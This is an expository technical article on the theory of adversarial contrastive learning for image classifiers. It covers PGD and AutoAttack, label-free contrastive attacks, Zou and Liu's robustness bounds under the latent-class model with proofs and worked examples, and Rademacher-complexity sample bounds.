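# Theoretical analyses of adversarial contrastive learning

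## What is adversarial contrastive learning, and what must a theory of it explain?

Adversarial contrastive learning trains an image-recognition network so that small, deliberate changes to an image are less likely to fool it, without using class labels in the main part of the training. It combines two older techniques: adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs that an attack has altered to fool it, and contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for two versions of one image and different outputs for different images. Three papers combined them in 2020. Two of them reported that a classifier built afterwards on such a network resists attack, even though the attacks in the first stage of training used no labels. Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, described the 2020 results as purely empirical and set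 out to supply a theory.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as an ordinary one but makes a classifier answer wrongly. Researchers set a limit on how much an attacker may change the original input. For images, the limit is usually an ε-ball in the ℓ∞ norm, the set of all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, mostly use ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

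Within the ball, the attacker wants the point where the classifier's loss is highest. Nobody can check every point, so attacks follow the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel once, by ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size η and, after each one, moves the image back into the ball if it has strayed outside:

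$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{(i)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(i)}, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and Π for the projection back into the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

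The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If the value is close to zero, no allowed perturbation can do much harm to a typical image. However, the inner problem has many local maxima, and PGD finds only one of them. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD is about the strongest attack possible using only gradients. The evidence is decent, but it can't rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss that no run reached.

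Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack, so a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced two failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when a classifier is very confident. Their replacement, AutoAttack, combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which only queries the classifier and needs no gradients. They tested it on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than published for all but two, with a drop of more than ten points for 13 models. Robust accuracy measured with PGD is therefore not comparable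 to robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack.

### Contrastive learning

The supervised attack above needs the label y, and labels are expensive. Contrastive learning makes a training task out of the images themselves. In SimCLR, the method of *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), random cropping, colour distortion and blur turn each image into two views. Both pass through an encoder f, which maps an image to a feature vector, and then through a small extra network that users discard after training. One view is the anchor, the other view of the same image is its positive, and views of other images are its negatives. The loss is

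$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{s(x,x^+)/t}}{e^{s(x,x^+)/t}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{s(x,x_i^-)/t}}$$

where s is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors (between −1 and 1), k is the number of negatives and t is a temperature that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The name InfoNCE goes back to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which reads the formula as an ordinary classification loss for picking the positive out of a line-up. The SimCLR paper calls its own version NT-Xent, but, as *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) observes, most later work says InfoNCE for both.

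For example, with one positive at similarity 0.8, two negatives at similarities 0.2 and −0.1, and t = 0.5, the three exponentials are e^1.6 ≈ 4.95, e^0.4 ≈ 1.49 and e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82. The positive's share of their sum is 4.95/7.26, or 68%, so the loss is −log 0.68 ≈ 0.38.

In the standard definition, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) writes out, the negatives are drawn independently from the whole data distribution, so some will show the same kind of thing as the anchor.

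### Attacking without a label

An attack needs something to get wrong. Ho and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that InfoNCE is already a classification loss in which every image in the batch is a class of its own, with the features of the images' views as the classifier's weights. The image's place in the batch can stand in for the missing label. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, named the resulting perturbation an instance-wise attack, because it makes the network mistake one image for another. Put into the min-max formula, the idea gives

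$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(x+\delta,\;x^+,\;x_1^-,\dots,x_k^-\,;f\big)\Big]$$

One step of training then runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images and make two random views of each.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and run PGD on one view of each image, raising its contrastive loss against the other view and against the views of other images.
3. Compute the loss again with the attacked views in place.
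4. Hold the perturbations fixed and adjust the encoder's weights to lower that loss.

In the calculation above, suppose that the attack lowers the anchor's similarity to its positive from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises its similarity to the first negative from 0.2 to 0.6. The positive's share then drops to 40% and the loss rises to 0.93. The update in step 4 changes the encoder so that the same perturbation moves the features less. Because the encoder has changed, the next batch needs new attacks, and every PGD step requires another backward pass through the network. *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (2023) is mainly about reducing this computation.

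The founding papers implement this outline differently. RoCL, the method of Kim and colleagues, attacks one view and adds the attacked copy to the set of positives, so the clean anchor is trained to match both its other view and its own attacked copy. A second term in the loss uses the attacked copy as an anchor. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the method called ACL, compares three arrangements. The first attacks both views and treats the two attacked copies as each other's positive. The second attacks only one view. The third, which worked best, adds an ordinary SimCLR loss on the clean pair to the loss on the attacked pair, and keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images because the two produce very different features.

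CLAE, from Ho and Vasconcelos, perturbs views with a single FGSM step on the loss of the whole batch, which makes each perturbed view a harder positive for its own image and a harder negative for all the others. They wanted better features rather than robustness. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, a simple classifier's accuracy on clean images rose from 53.8% to 55.5%.

These differences matter when proving theorems. In *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Luo, Wang and Wang (2023) write the general objective with the anchor, positive and negatives all perturbed at once. Zou and Liu analyse a risk in which only the anchor is perturbed, which is close to RoCL's attack but not to ACL's.

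### Three ways of using the encoder

After this stage, the encoder's features distinguish images but don't assign them to classes. The next stage uses labels to train a classifier, in one of three ways. A linear probe freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on the features of clean, labelled images; this is the standard test of any contrastive encoder. An adversarially trained linear layer also leaves the encoder frozen, but the classifier learns from images attacked using their labels. Full adversarial finetuning starts from the encoder and retrains the whole network on labelled, attacked images.

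Luo and colleagues ran all three on CIFAR-10 in 2023. The figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| How the encoder was trained | Linear probe | Adversarially trained linear layer | Full adversarial finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23 | 47.00 | 48.96 |
| RoCL | 26.12 | 29.69 | 45.02 |
| ACL | 37.62 | 40.91 | 49.46 |

RoCL trails ACL by more than eleven points under the linear probe and by about four after full finetuning. Much of the robustness in the last column comes from the labelled stage. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues found that full adversarial finetuning reached 49.36% robust accuracy under PGD when it started from random weights and 52.82% when it started from an ACL encoder, so the label-free stage added about three and a half points. The first column is the most relevant to a theory of what label-free training does, because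 labels contribute to the robustness in the other two.

### The puzzle

In the first column the protection is real. Kim and colleagues put a linear probe on an ordinary SimCLR encoder and got 91.25% of clean CIFAR-10 test images right, but only 0.63% of images under a PGD attack with ε = 8/255. With a RoCL encoder the figures were 83.71% and 40.27%. Supervised adversarial training, with labels throughout, reached 81.63% and 44.50%. (The 40.27% and the 26.12% in the table are both RoCL, but the attack is not the only difference: the encoder in the table was also less accurate on clean images, at 77.90%.)

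It is not obvious why this should work, because the attacker at test time raises a classification loss, while the encoder was trained against attacks on a contrastive loss. A perturbation that shifts the features of one cat photograph towards those of another cat can raise the contrastive loss a good deal without changing the predicted class. The contrastive loss also doesn't indicate where the boundary between cats and dogs will later be. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) treats this mismatch of tasks as the main obstacle, and warns that a network easily loses its robustness when it is transferred from one task to the other.

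Label-free attacks seem to be partly class attacks. When Ho and Vasconcelos fed their perturbed images to the later classifier, its loss rose more than under random noise of the same size, but its accuracy fell by about 20%, a much smaller drop than label-based attacks usually cause. Kim and colleagues computed instance-wise attacks on a RoCL network and used them against a separate classifier that had been adversarially trained with labels. Its accuracy fell to 47.25%, but doubling the size limit left it almost unchanged at 47.42%, which is odd because a larger limit usually makes an attack stronger. The method perturbs images after random cropping and colour changes, and those changes may account for part of the drop.

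A good theory should also explain why the protection is incomplete. Luo and colleagues noted that the best label-free method before theirs reached 37.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.2% for supervised adversarial training. In training without attacks, the corresponding gap on CIFAR-10 was under one point, so something about attacks had caused the larger gap. Their own method closed it on that benchmark.

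### Two gaps, and a third question

Zou and Liu define three quantities. The first, which a researcher can measure during training, is the average contrastive loss under attack over n training tuples, each consisting of an anchor, a positive and k negatives. The second, the adversarial contrastive risk, is the same loss averaged over the whole data distribution. The third, the downstream robust risk, is the expected loss under attack of a classifier built on the encoder. Users care about this third quantity, so the argument has to connect the training average to it through the adversarial contrastive risk.

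The first gap is between training loss and population loss. An encoder flexible enough to memorise its training tuples could have a low loss on them and a high loss on all others. Attacks make this worse because the encoder has to perform well on a whole ball around each image, and earlier work on supervised learning showed that robust training needs more data than ordinary training. The theorems also concern the true inner maximum, which PGD can underestimate but never exceed, so the training loss recorded in an experiment may be lower than the quantity in the theorem.

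The second gap is between the population contrastive loss, which measures how well an encoder tells images apart, and the downstream risk of misclassifying images under attack. This gap would remain even with unlimited data. Relating the two requires an assumption that links positives to classes, usually the latent-class model, in which an anchor and its positive are independent draws from the same hidden class.

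Even if both gaps close, lowering the contrastive loss could sometimes be the wrong thing to do, and the calculation above contains two ways this can happen. If the first negative belongs to the anchor's own class, it is a false negative, and training pushes apart two images that the later classifier must put together. The second problem arises even with a genuine negative. After the attack, the anchor was closer to that negative (0.6) than to its own positive (0.5), yet adversarial contrastive learning still uses such attacked copies as positives. It pulls the clean image towards a copy that now resembles a different image, while pushing the clean image away from that different image. Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022) call this identity confusion in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*.

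## Why does an attack that uses no labels protect a later classifier?

Under one assumption about where positives come from, the attack used in label-free training is at least as strong as the later attack on the classifier. An encoder that is robust to the label-free attack therefore supports a robust classifier. Zou and Liu proved this, but the result's weakness is that real training violates the assumption.

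### The latent-class model and the mean classifier

The set-up comes from Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, who studied contrastive learning without attacks. They suppose that hidden classes lie behind the unlabelled data. Class c comes up with probability ρ(c) and has its own distribution D_c over inputs. For the class "dog", D_c gives high probability to images with dogs in them. A training tuple with one negative then arises like this:

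1. Draw a class c⁺ from ρ, and draw the anchor x and the positive x⁺ independently from that class.
2. Draw another class c⁻ from ρ, ignoring the earlier draw, and draw the negative x⁻ from it.
3. Show the learner the three images but not the classes.

Because c⁻ is drawn independently of c⁺, the two classes are the same with probability τ = Σ ρ(c)², the collision probability. This is 0.1 for ten equally common classes and 0.01 for a hundred.

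The downstream tasks use the same classes and distributions. In the simplest kind, someone picks two different classes at random and asks which one a new image comes from.

The proof uses a simple classifier called the mean classifier. It gives each class the weight vector μ_c, the average feature of that class, scores an image by the dot product μ_c·f(x), and picks the class with the highest score. A trained linear classifier does at least as well on the loss it minimises, but often not much better. Arora and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and compared the two classifiers on random two-class tasks, where the trained classifier got 93.2% right and the mean classifier 92.0%. The mean classifier still got 90.6% when each class average used only five labelled images.

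Its use in the proof is that its loss looks almost exactly like a contrastive loss. Write ℓ(v) for a loss on the margin v, the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. The two losses are

$$\text{downstream: } \ell\big(f(x)\cdot(\mu_{c^+}-\mu_{c^-})\big)\qquad\qquad \text{contrastive: } \ell\big(f(x)\cdot(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big)$$

In the contrastive loss, one random image from each class stands in for the class average. So contrastive learning already trains the encoder against a classifier, though a very noisy one built from a single example per class.

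The two relevant choices of ℓ are the logistic loss, log₂(1+e^(−v)), and the hinge loss, max(0, 1−v). The logistic loss turns the contrastive formula into InfoNCE with one negative, dot products as similarities and a temperature of 1, measured in bits. The hinge loss is zero only when the correct class scores higher by at least 1. Both losses are convex and equal 1 at v = 0. They are also at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong, so a bound on either loss is also a bound on the error rate.

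### The theorem

Now let an attacker move the anchor by some δ of size at most ε. The adversarial contrastive risk and the robust risk of the mean classifier are

$$R_{\text{con}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta)\cdot(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big)\Big]$$

$$R^{\mu}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta)\cdot(\mu_{c^+}-\mu_{c^-})\big)\;\Big|\;c^+\neq c^-\Big]$$

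The downstream robust risk R_rob(f) is the same as the second quantity, except that each task gets the linear classifier with the lowest robust risk instead of the mean classifier. Let f̂ be the encoder, out of some set F of candidates, with the lowest average contrastive loss under attack on n training tuples. Theorem 8 of Zou and Liu then holds for a bounded convex ℓ and, with high probability over the draw of the tuples, for every f in F:

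$$R_{\text{rob}}(\hat f)\;\le\;R^{\mu}_{\text{rob}}(\hat f)\;\le\;\frac{R_{\text{con}}(f)-\tau\,\ell(0)}{1-\tau}+\frac{G_n}{1-\tau}$$

G_n is the estimation term, which shrinks as n grows, at a rate that depends on how flexible the encoders in F are. If we ignore this term, the theorem shows that any encoder with a low adversarial contrastive risk gives a guarantee about classification under attack. Subtracting τℓ(0) corrects for false negatives, on which no encoder can be expected to do well, and dividing by 1−τ rescales what remains.

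### The proof

For any encoder f:

1. **Swap the classifier.** The best linear classifier for a task has a robust risk no higher than the mean classifier's, because the mean classifier is one of the linear classifiers it competes with. A bound on the mean classifier is therefore enough.
2. **Use convexity.** Fix a perturbation δ. The vector μ_{c⁺} − μ_{c⁻} is the average of f(x⁺) − f(x⁻) over random positives and negatives. A convex loss of an average is at most the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality), so swapping the class averages for random examples can only raise the expected loss.
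3. **Let the attacker see the draw.** So far the attacker has to choose one δ that works well on average over all positives and negatives. In training, the attacker chooses δ after seeing the actual positive and negative, and extra information can't make an attacker weaker.
4. **Remove the same-class draws.** With probability τ, the positive and the negative share a class. Then μ_{c⁺} − μ_{c⁻} = 0, and the mean classifier's loss is ℓ(0) whatever the attacker does. With probability 1−τ the classes differ, and the loss is the one in the definition of R^μ_rob.

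Put together,

$$(1-\tau)R^{\mu}_{\text{rob}}(f)+\tau\ell(0)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x^+,x^-}\,\ell(\cdot)\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\ell(\cdot)\Big]=R_{\text{con}}(f)$$

where ℓ(·) is the contrastive loss of the attacked anchor. Solving for R^μ_rob gives the bound, and G_n then pays for having trained on n tuples and not on the whole distribution.

The argument is the same one Arora and colleagues used for clean images, except that the attacker has extra information. Zou and Liu also had to work out a new estimation term, which takes up most of their 54-page paper.

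The theorem shows that if the worst contrastive loss any perturbation can cause is low, the worst classification loss is low as well. The perturbation that maximises the contrastive loss doesn't have to be effective against the classifier. This is consistent with the modest damage that Ho and Vasconcelos's label-free perturbations did to a later classifier. Such a perturbation points away from one particular positive and towards one particular negative, which poorly approximates the direction between two class averages.

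The final step requires the two classes in each downstream task to be equally common. Arora and colleagues state this assumption for their main theorems. Zou and Liu instead appeal to the symmetry between c⁺ and c⁻, which is enough only when the task is balanced, so their argument has a small gap. Their version for several negatives, below, includes a factor that accounts for unbalanced tasks.

### A worked example

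Suppose each input is a single number and the encoder leaves it unchanged, so f(x) = x. One class consists of the points 0.4 and 0.8, the other of −0.4 and −0.8, and all four are equally likely. The loss is the hinge loss, ε is 0.2, and τ is 0.5 because there are two classes.

The class averages are 0.6 and −0.6, so the mean classifier's margin on a point x of the positive class is 1.2x. The strongest attack moves the point towards zero, from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.8 to 0.6. The margins are then 0.24 and 0.72, and the losses are 0.76 and 0.28, which average to a robust risk of 0.52. The negative class gives the same losses by symmetry.

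In the contrastive risk, the negative can come from either class. When it comes from the other class, the attacker again moves the anchor towards zero, whatever the draw, and the average loss is again 0.52. When it comes from the anchor's own class, the margin is x(x⁺ − x⁻), and the best move depends on the draw. The attacker lowers the anchor if the positive is 0.8 and the negative is 0.4, and raises it if those values are swapped. The average loss is then 1.04. An attacker who couldn't see the draw would achieve an average loss of only 1.

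| | No attack | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the best linear classifier | 0 | 0 |
| Risk of the mean classifier | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Contrastive loss, negative from the other class | 0.315 | 0.52 |
| Contrastive loss, negative from the same class | 1 | 1.04 |
| Contrastive risk overall | 0.658 | 0.78 |
| Bound on the downstream risk | 0.315 | 0.56 |

Without an attack, the bound exceeds the mean classifier's risk by 0.035, all of it due to convexity. For example, when the anchor and the positive are both 0.8 and the negative is −0.8, the margin is 1.28, but the hinge loss stays at zero for any margin above 1. Under attack, no margin exceeds 1, so convexity adds nothing to the gap here. The gap is then 0.04, and it arises only when the negative comes from the anchor's class, because the attacker can see which examples were drawn.

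These losses are small compared with the one in the top row. The best linear classifier has a robust risk of zero, because larger weights push the margins above 1. Even the mean classifier gets every attacked point right, since no perturbation moves a point across zero. Yet a bound of 0.56 guarantees only that the error rate is at most 56%, which is worse than tossing a coin, so the theorem can be true and still be of little use for judging a particular encoder.

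The bound can also be exact. Take the encoder that maps every positive number to 1 and every negative number to −1. Different-class negatives now give a margin of 2 and no loss, same-class negatives give a loss of 1, and the contrastive risk is 0.5. The bound is (0.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0. Minimising the adversarial contrastive risk would lead to this encoder, or one just as good, because under the latent-class model no encoder can have a risk below τℓ(0), which is 0.5 here. So the bound is most informative about encoders that map each class to a tight cluster and keep it there under attack.

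### Averaging over blocks

If a random image is a noisy stand-in for a class average, the average of several images should be a better one. Arora and colleagues proposed this for clean training, and Zou and Liu carried it over to attacks in their Theorem 10. Draw b positives from the anchor's class and b negatives from one other draw of a class, and define

$$R_{\text{block}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\Big(f(x+\delta)\cdot\Big(\tfrac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}f(x_i^+)-\tfrac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}f(x_i^-)\Big)\Big)\Big]$$

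Then, for every encoder,

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)\;\le\;\frac{R_{\text{block}}(f)-\tau\ell(0)}{1-\tau}\;\le\;\frac{R_{\text{con}}(f)-\tau\ell(0)}{1-\tau}$$

The reason is again convexity, which makes the loss of a block at most the average loss of its b pairs. The attacker also gains less from seeing the draw, because block averages vary less from draw to draw. In the example above, b = 2 lowers the same-class loss from 1.04 to 1.03 and the bound from 0.56 to 0.55. At b = 10 the bound is about 0.534, and as b grows it approaches the mean classifier's 0.52. It can't go lower, so averaging doesn't reduce the gap between the mean classifier and the best one.

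Zou and Liu tested block sizes b from 1 to 10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, then attacked the mean classifier with FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.01 and 0.02. Larger blocks gave higher accuracy under attack on both datasets, which is consistent with the theorem. In experiments without adversarial attacks, Arora and colleagues found that accuracy on two-class CIFAR-100 tasks rose from 88.1% at b = 2 to 89.6% at b = 5, but only to 89.7% at b = 10.

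This supports the theorem only modestly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacks could change each pixel by at most about 2.5 or 5 brightness steps out of 255, less than the usual 8. A larger block also puts more images into every update and makes the loss less noisy, which could help training regardless of the bound. A tighter bound for every encoder also doesn't guarantee that the encoder with the lowest block loss is more robust.

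Blocks are also hard to obtain without labels. The sentences of a paragraph can form a block because they tend to share a topic, but a collection of separate photographs doesn't show which ones contain the same kind of thing. Several views of one photograph don't qualify, because the theorem needs independent draws from the class. Zou and Liu ran the experiment to check their theory, not to propose the block loss as a way to improve robustness.

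### Several negatives

Practical training uses many negatives per anchor, and Theorem 16 of Zou and Liu covers the case of k negatives. The loss then takes k margins, one per negative. Dropping some negatives must never raise the loss, and splitting the negatives into two groups must give two losses that add up to at least the original. The hinge and logistic losses both meet these conditions.

The tasks change too. To make one, draw the anchor's class and k further classes from ρ, start again if the anchor's class comes up among the others, and keep the distinct classes that remain. Write 𝓡_rob for the average robust risk over such tasks. If there are finitely many classes, each with positive probability, then with high probability

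$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(\hat f)\;\le\;\alpha\,\big(R_{\text{con}}(f)+G_n\big)-\beta$$

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\tau_k}\,\max_{T}\frac{p_{\max}(T)}{\rho_{\min}(T)},\qquad \beta=\alpha\,\tau_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_N(0)\,\big|\,N\ge1\big]$$

Here N is the number of false negatives in a tuple, and τ_k is the probability that there is at least one. The term ℓ_N(0) is the loss when N negatives all tie with the positive, which is 1 for the hinge loss and log₂(1+N) for the logistic loss. For a task T, p_max(T) is the share of the labelled data in its most common class, and ρ_min(T) is the probability, among contrastive draws that produce T, that the anchor comes from the class least likely to supply it. When the classes are equally common, the ratio of p_max(T) to ρ_min(T) is 1 and α is 1/(1−τ_k).

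The proof takes the same approach and twice uses the condition on dropping negatives. In tuples without false negatives, it drops negatives that repeat a class already in the tuple, leaving the mean classifier's loss on a task. In tuples with false negatives, it keeps only the false negatives, whose margins against the class average are all zero.

### Positives are two views of one image

The latent-class model assumes that the positive is drawn independently from the anchor's class, so a photograph of one dog might be paired with a photograph of another. SimCLR and the adversarial methods based on it instead use another crop of the same photograph. For this reason, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) call the independence assumption impractical in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*.

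The proof fails at the convexity step, which replaces f(x⁺) with its average given the anchor. Under the model, that average is μ_{c⁺}. If x⁺ is instead another view of the same photograph, the average is the mean feature of that photograph's views. The argument then bounds the loss of a hypothetical classifier that has a separate weight vector for every photograph, and it does not involve the class.

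In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, all views of one image share exactly the same feature, and the features of different images are scattered at random over a sphere. InfoNCE is at its minimum because the positives match perfectly and the negatives are spread as widely as possible. But images of one class are no closer together than images of different classes, so with many images a classifier does hardly better than chance.

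An attack doesn't rule out an encoder that gives each image its own random feature. As long as the ε-balls around the views of different images don't overlap, a flexible enough network can give every point in an image's balls the same feature. Perturbations then don't change the features, so the adversarial contrastive risk equals the clean one, but robust accuracy is still at chance. With random features of unit length in 128 dimensions, the hinge contrastive risk is about 0.035, because most negatives are nearly at right angles to the anchor. For ten equal classes, Theorem 8 then puts the downstream risk at (0.035 − 0.1)/0.9, or about −0.07, which is impossible because a hinge loss can't be negative. The model excludes such an encoder because it implies a contrastive risk of at least τℓ(0), but that bound need not hold when the positive pair is two views of one photograph.

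*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) defends the assumption by making the classes narrower, arguing that it remains plausible if a latent class is something like a specific type of car. Two views of one car do look more like independent draws from "red hatchbacks seen from the left" than from "cars". But the theorem's downstream tasks consist of those same classes, so its guarantee becomes narrower too. If each photograph is its own class, the assumption holds perfectly, but the theorem guarantees only that a classifier can tell individual photographs apart.

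A more promising repair is to keep the realistic positives and pay for them. Take unit-length features and the hinge loss, and suppose that the two views always share a class. Replacing the clean positive f(x⁺) with μ_{c⁺} changes the margin by at most the distance between them, wherever the attacker has moved the anchor. The rest of the proof goes through, and the result is

$$R^{\mu}_{\text{rob}}(f)\;\le\;\frac{R_{\text{con}}(f)+\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x^+)-\mu_{c^+}\|-\tau\ell(0)}{1-\tau}$$

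Using two views therefore adds a term to the bound, equal to the average distance of clean features from their class mean. For the scattered encoder that distance is close to 1, so the bound rises to about 1.04. This removes the contradiction, but the bound no longer gives a useful guarantee. The attack does not affect the extra term, so most of what is known about clean contrastive learning should help here.

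Zhang and colleagues have a clean bound with a similar term, the spread of features within a class, and a theory of when training makes it small. Heavy cropping can make views of two different cars nearly identical, for instance when both show a tyre. Training that matches views of the same image then pulls the two cars together in feature space. The theory links images that share a view and assumes that a chain of links joins any two images in the same class. If views of one image are at most a distance a apart in feature space, and each class has an image within D links of all the others, the spread adds at most 2Da to the bound. If two views of the same image have different labels with probability m, the bound grows by another 4√m, so a 1% rate adds 0.4.

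Other recent work describes the same penalties differently. *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?* (2025) separates the spread among pairs that share a label from the spread among pairs that don't, which can occur when a crop misses the object. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) keeps the latent-class bound and adds explicit distances between augmented images, including the smallest distance between views of two different images of one class. None of these bounds includes an attacker. Until someone proves that adversarial training also keeps classes connected and compact, Theorem 8 explains the protection under idealised positives, and extending it to real positives depends on a condition that researchers would have to measure.

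### Smaller departures from the theorem

Normalised features are the least serious problem, because Theorem 8 holds for any set of encoders, including those whose outputs all have length 1. It also covers dividing similarities by a temperature t, which is the same as multiplying features by 1/√t. Normalisation does limit how good the guarantee can get. With unit-length features the margin can't exceed 2/t, so at t = 1 the logistic loss on a different-class negative, and therefore the bound, is at least 0.18. At t = 0.5 this floor drops to 0.026. Zou and Liu derive their specific estimation terms for linear maps and fully connected networks without the normalising step.

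The theorem, unlike ACL, attacks only the anchor because the positive and the negative stand in for the classifier's weights, which an attacker can't change at test time. Attacking all the images also gives a valid bound, since an attacker who can change every image can choose to change only the anchor. The fully attacked risk is therefore at least as high as R_con and can replace it in the bound, though the bound becomes looser.

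PGD is more of a problem because it can underestimate the worst-case contrastive risk, which makes the computed bound too low. In the worked example, if a weak attack moved each anchor by only 0.1 instead of 0.2, the measured contrastive risk would be 0.718, and the formula would give 0.435, which is below the true robust risk of 0.52. A number computed with PGD is therefore an estimate of the bound, and its reliability depends on how close PGD comes to the worst case.

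The theorem's classifiers also differ slightly from those in the usual tests. R_rob refers to the linear classifier with the lowest risk under attack, which adversarial training of a linear layer aims to find. A linear probe trained on clean images may rely on features that help on those images but that an attacker can easily change. Its robust risk could then exceed the mean classifier's, which Theorem 8 does not rule out. Full adversarial finetuning changes the encoder, so the theorem does not apply to the finetuned network.

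The guarantee is also only an average over tasks. With one negative, it concerns two-class tasks, and CIFAR-10 has 45 of those. An average robust risk of 0.1 allows a loss of 1 on four pairs, such as cat against dog, where the classifier may be useless. Telling all the classes apart at once is harder. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Arora and colleagues, the encoder that supported 93.2% accuracy on two-class tasks supported only 36.9% on the full hundred-class task, which their theory doesn't cover. Theorem 16 can cover the full ten-class task on CIFAR-10 with nine negatives, but its bound is divided by the probability that those negatives include all nine other classes. That probability is 9!/9⁹, so the bound grows by a factor of more than a thousand.

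Under the latent-class model, a low adversarial contrastive risk is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Arora and colleagues describe an encoder that separates two classes perfectly along one direction but has a large component of size r, irrelevant to the classes, along another. Dot products mix the two, so the contrastive loss grows like r². An encoder that maps every image to zero has a contrastive loss of exactly 1, so training would select it instead, although it is useless for classification. Theorem 8 reduces to this clean case when ε = 0, so a robust encoder may exist that label-free training would never select.

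## How many unlabelled examples does the guarantee need?

Theorem 8 guarantees robustness only up to the estimation term G_n, which allows for the finite training sample. Attacks make this term important. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) gives the example of a network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with labels, which classified about 96% of attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. Zou and Liu worked out how G_n depends on the encoder, the attack and n. Their bound shrinks like 1/√n, but for a network of practical size it would take quadrillions of training tuples to guarantee anything.

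### Fitting random signs

Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class of functions can fit pure noise. Toss a coin for each training tuple z_i to get a sign σ_i of +1 or −1, then look for the function in the class H whose values best match the signs. The complexity is the match one can expect on average:

$$\mathfrak{R}_n(H)=\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,h(z_i)\Big]$$

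A single fixed function scores zero, because the signs are as likely to disagree with it as to agree. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 scores 1. A class with only two functions, one always +1 and the other always −1, falls between these extremes. It scores 0.5 on three tuples, because three signs always have a majority and one of the functions matches it, but only about 0.004 on 50,000 tuples.

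If the loss lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1−κ every encoder in the class satisfies

$$R_{\text{con}}(f)\;\le\;\hat R_{\text{con}}(f)+2\,\mathfrak{R}_n(G)+3B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\kappa)}{2n}}$$

where R̂_con is the average training loss under attack and G is the class of attacked contrastive losses, one for each encoder. The bound has to hold for every encoder at once because training chooses the encoder after seeing the tuples. The last term is harmless: with 50,000 tuples and κ = 0.05 it is about 0.018B. The difficulty is in 𝕽_n(G).

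The loss function itself adds little. If the loss changes by at most η per unit of margin, 𝕽_n(G) is at most η times the complexity of the attacked margins,

$$h_f(x,x^+,x^-)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} f(x+\delta)\cdot\big(f(x^+)-f(x^-)\big)$$

η is 1 for the hinge loss and 1.44 for the logistic loss in bits. Zou and Liu's explicit bounds are for these margins, with one negative per anchor.

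### Counting encoders

A class of N functions with values between −1 and 1 has complexity at most √(2 log N / n). A class of neural networks is infinite, so the proof replaces it with a finite set of representatives. The covering number at scale u is the smallest number of representatives needed to put every function in the class within distance u of at least one of them.

If P weights form a vector of length at most r, then (1+2r/u)^P representatives are enough to cover all such vectors at scale u. With r = 1 and u = 0.1 that is 21^P, whose logarithm is about 3P, so the complexity bound grows like √(P/n). Dudley's integral combines the covers at all scales u, so there is no need to pick one, but the factor √(P/n) remains.

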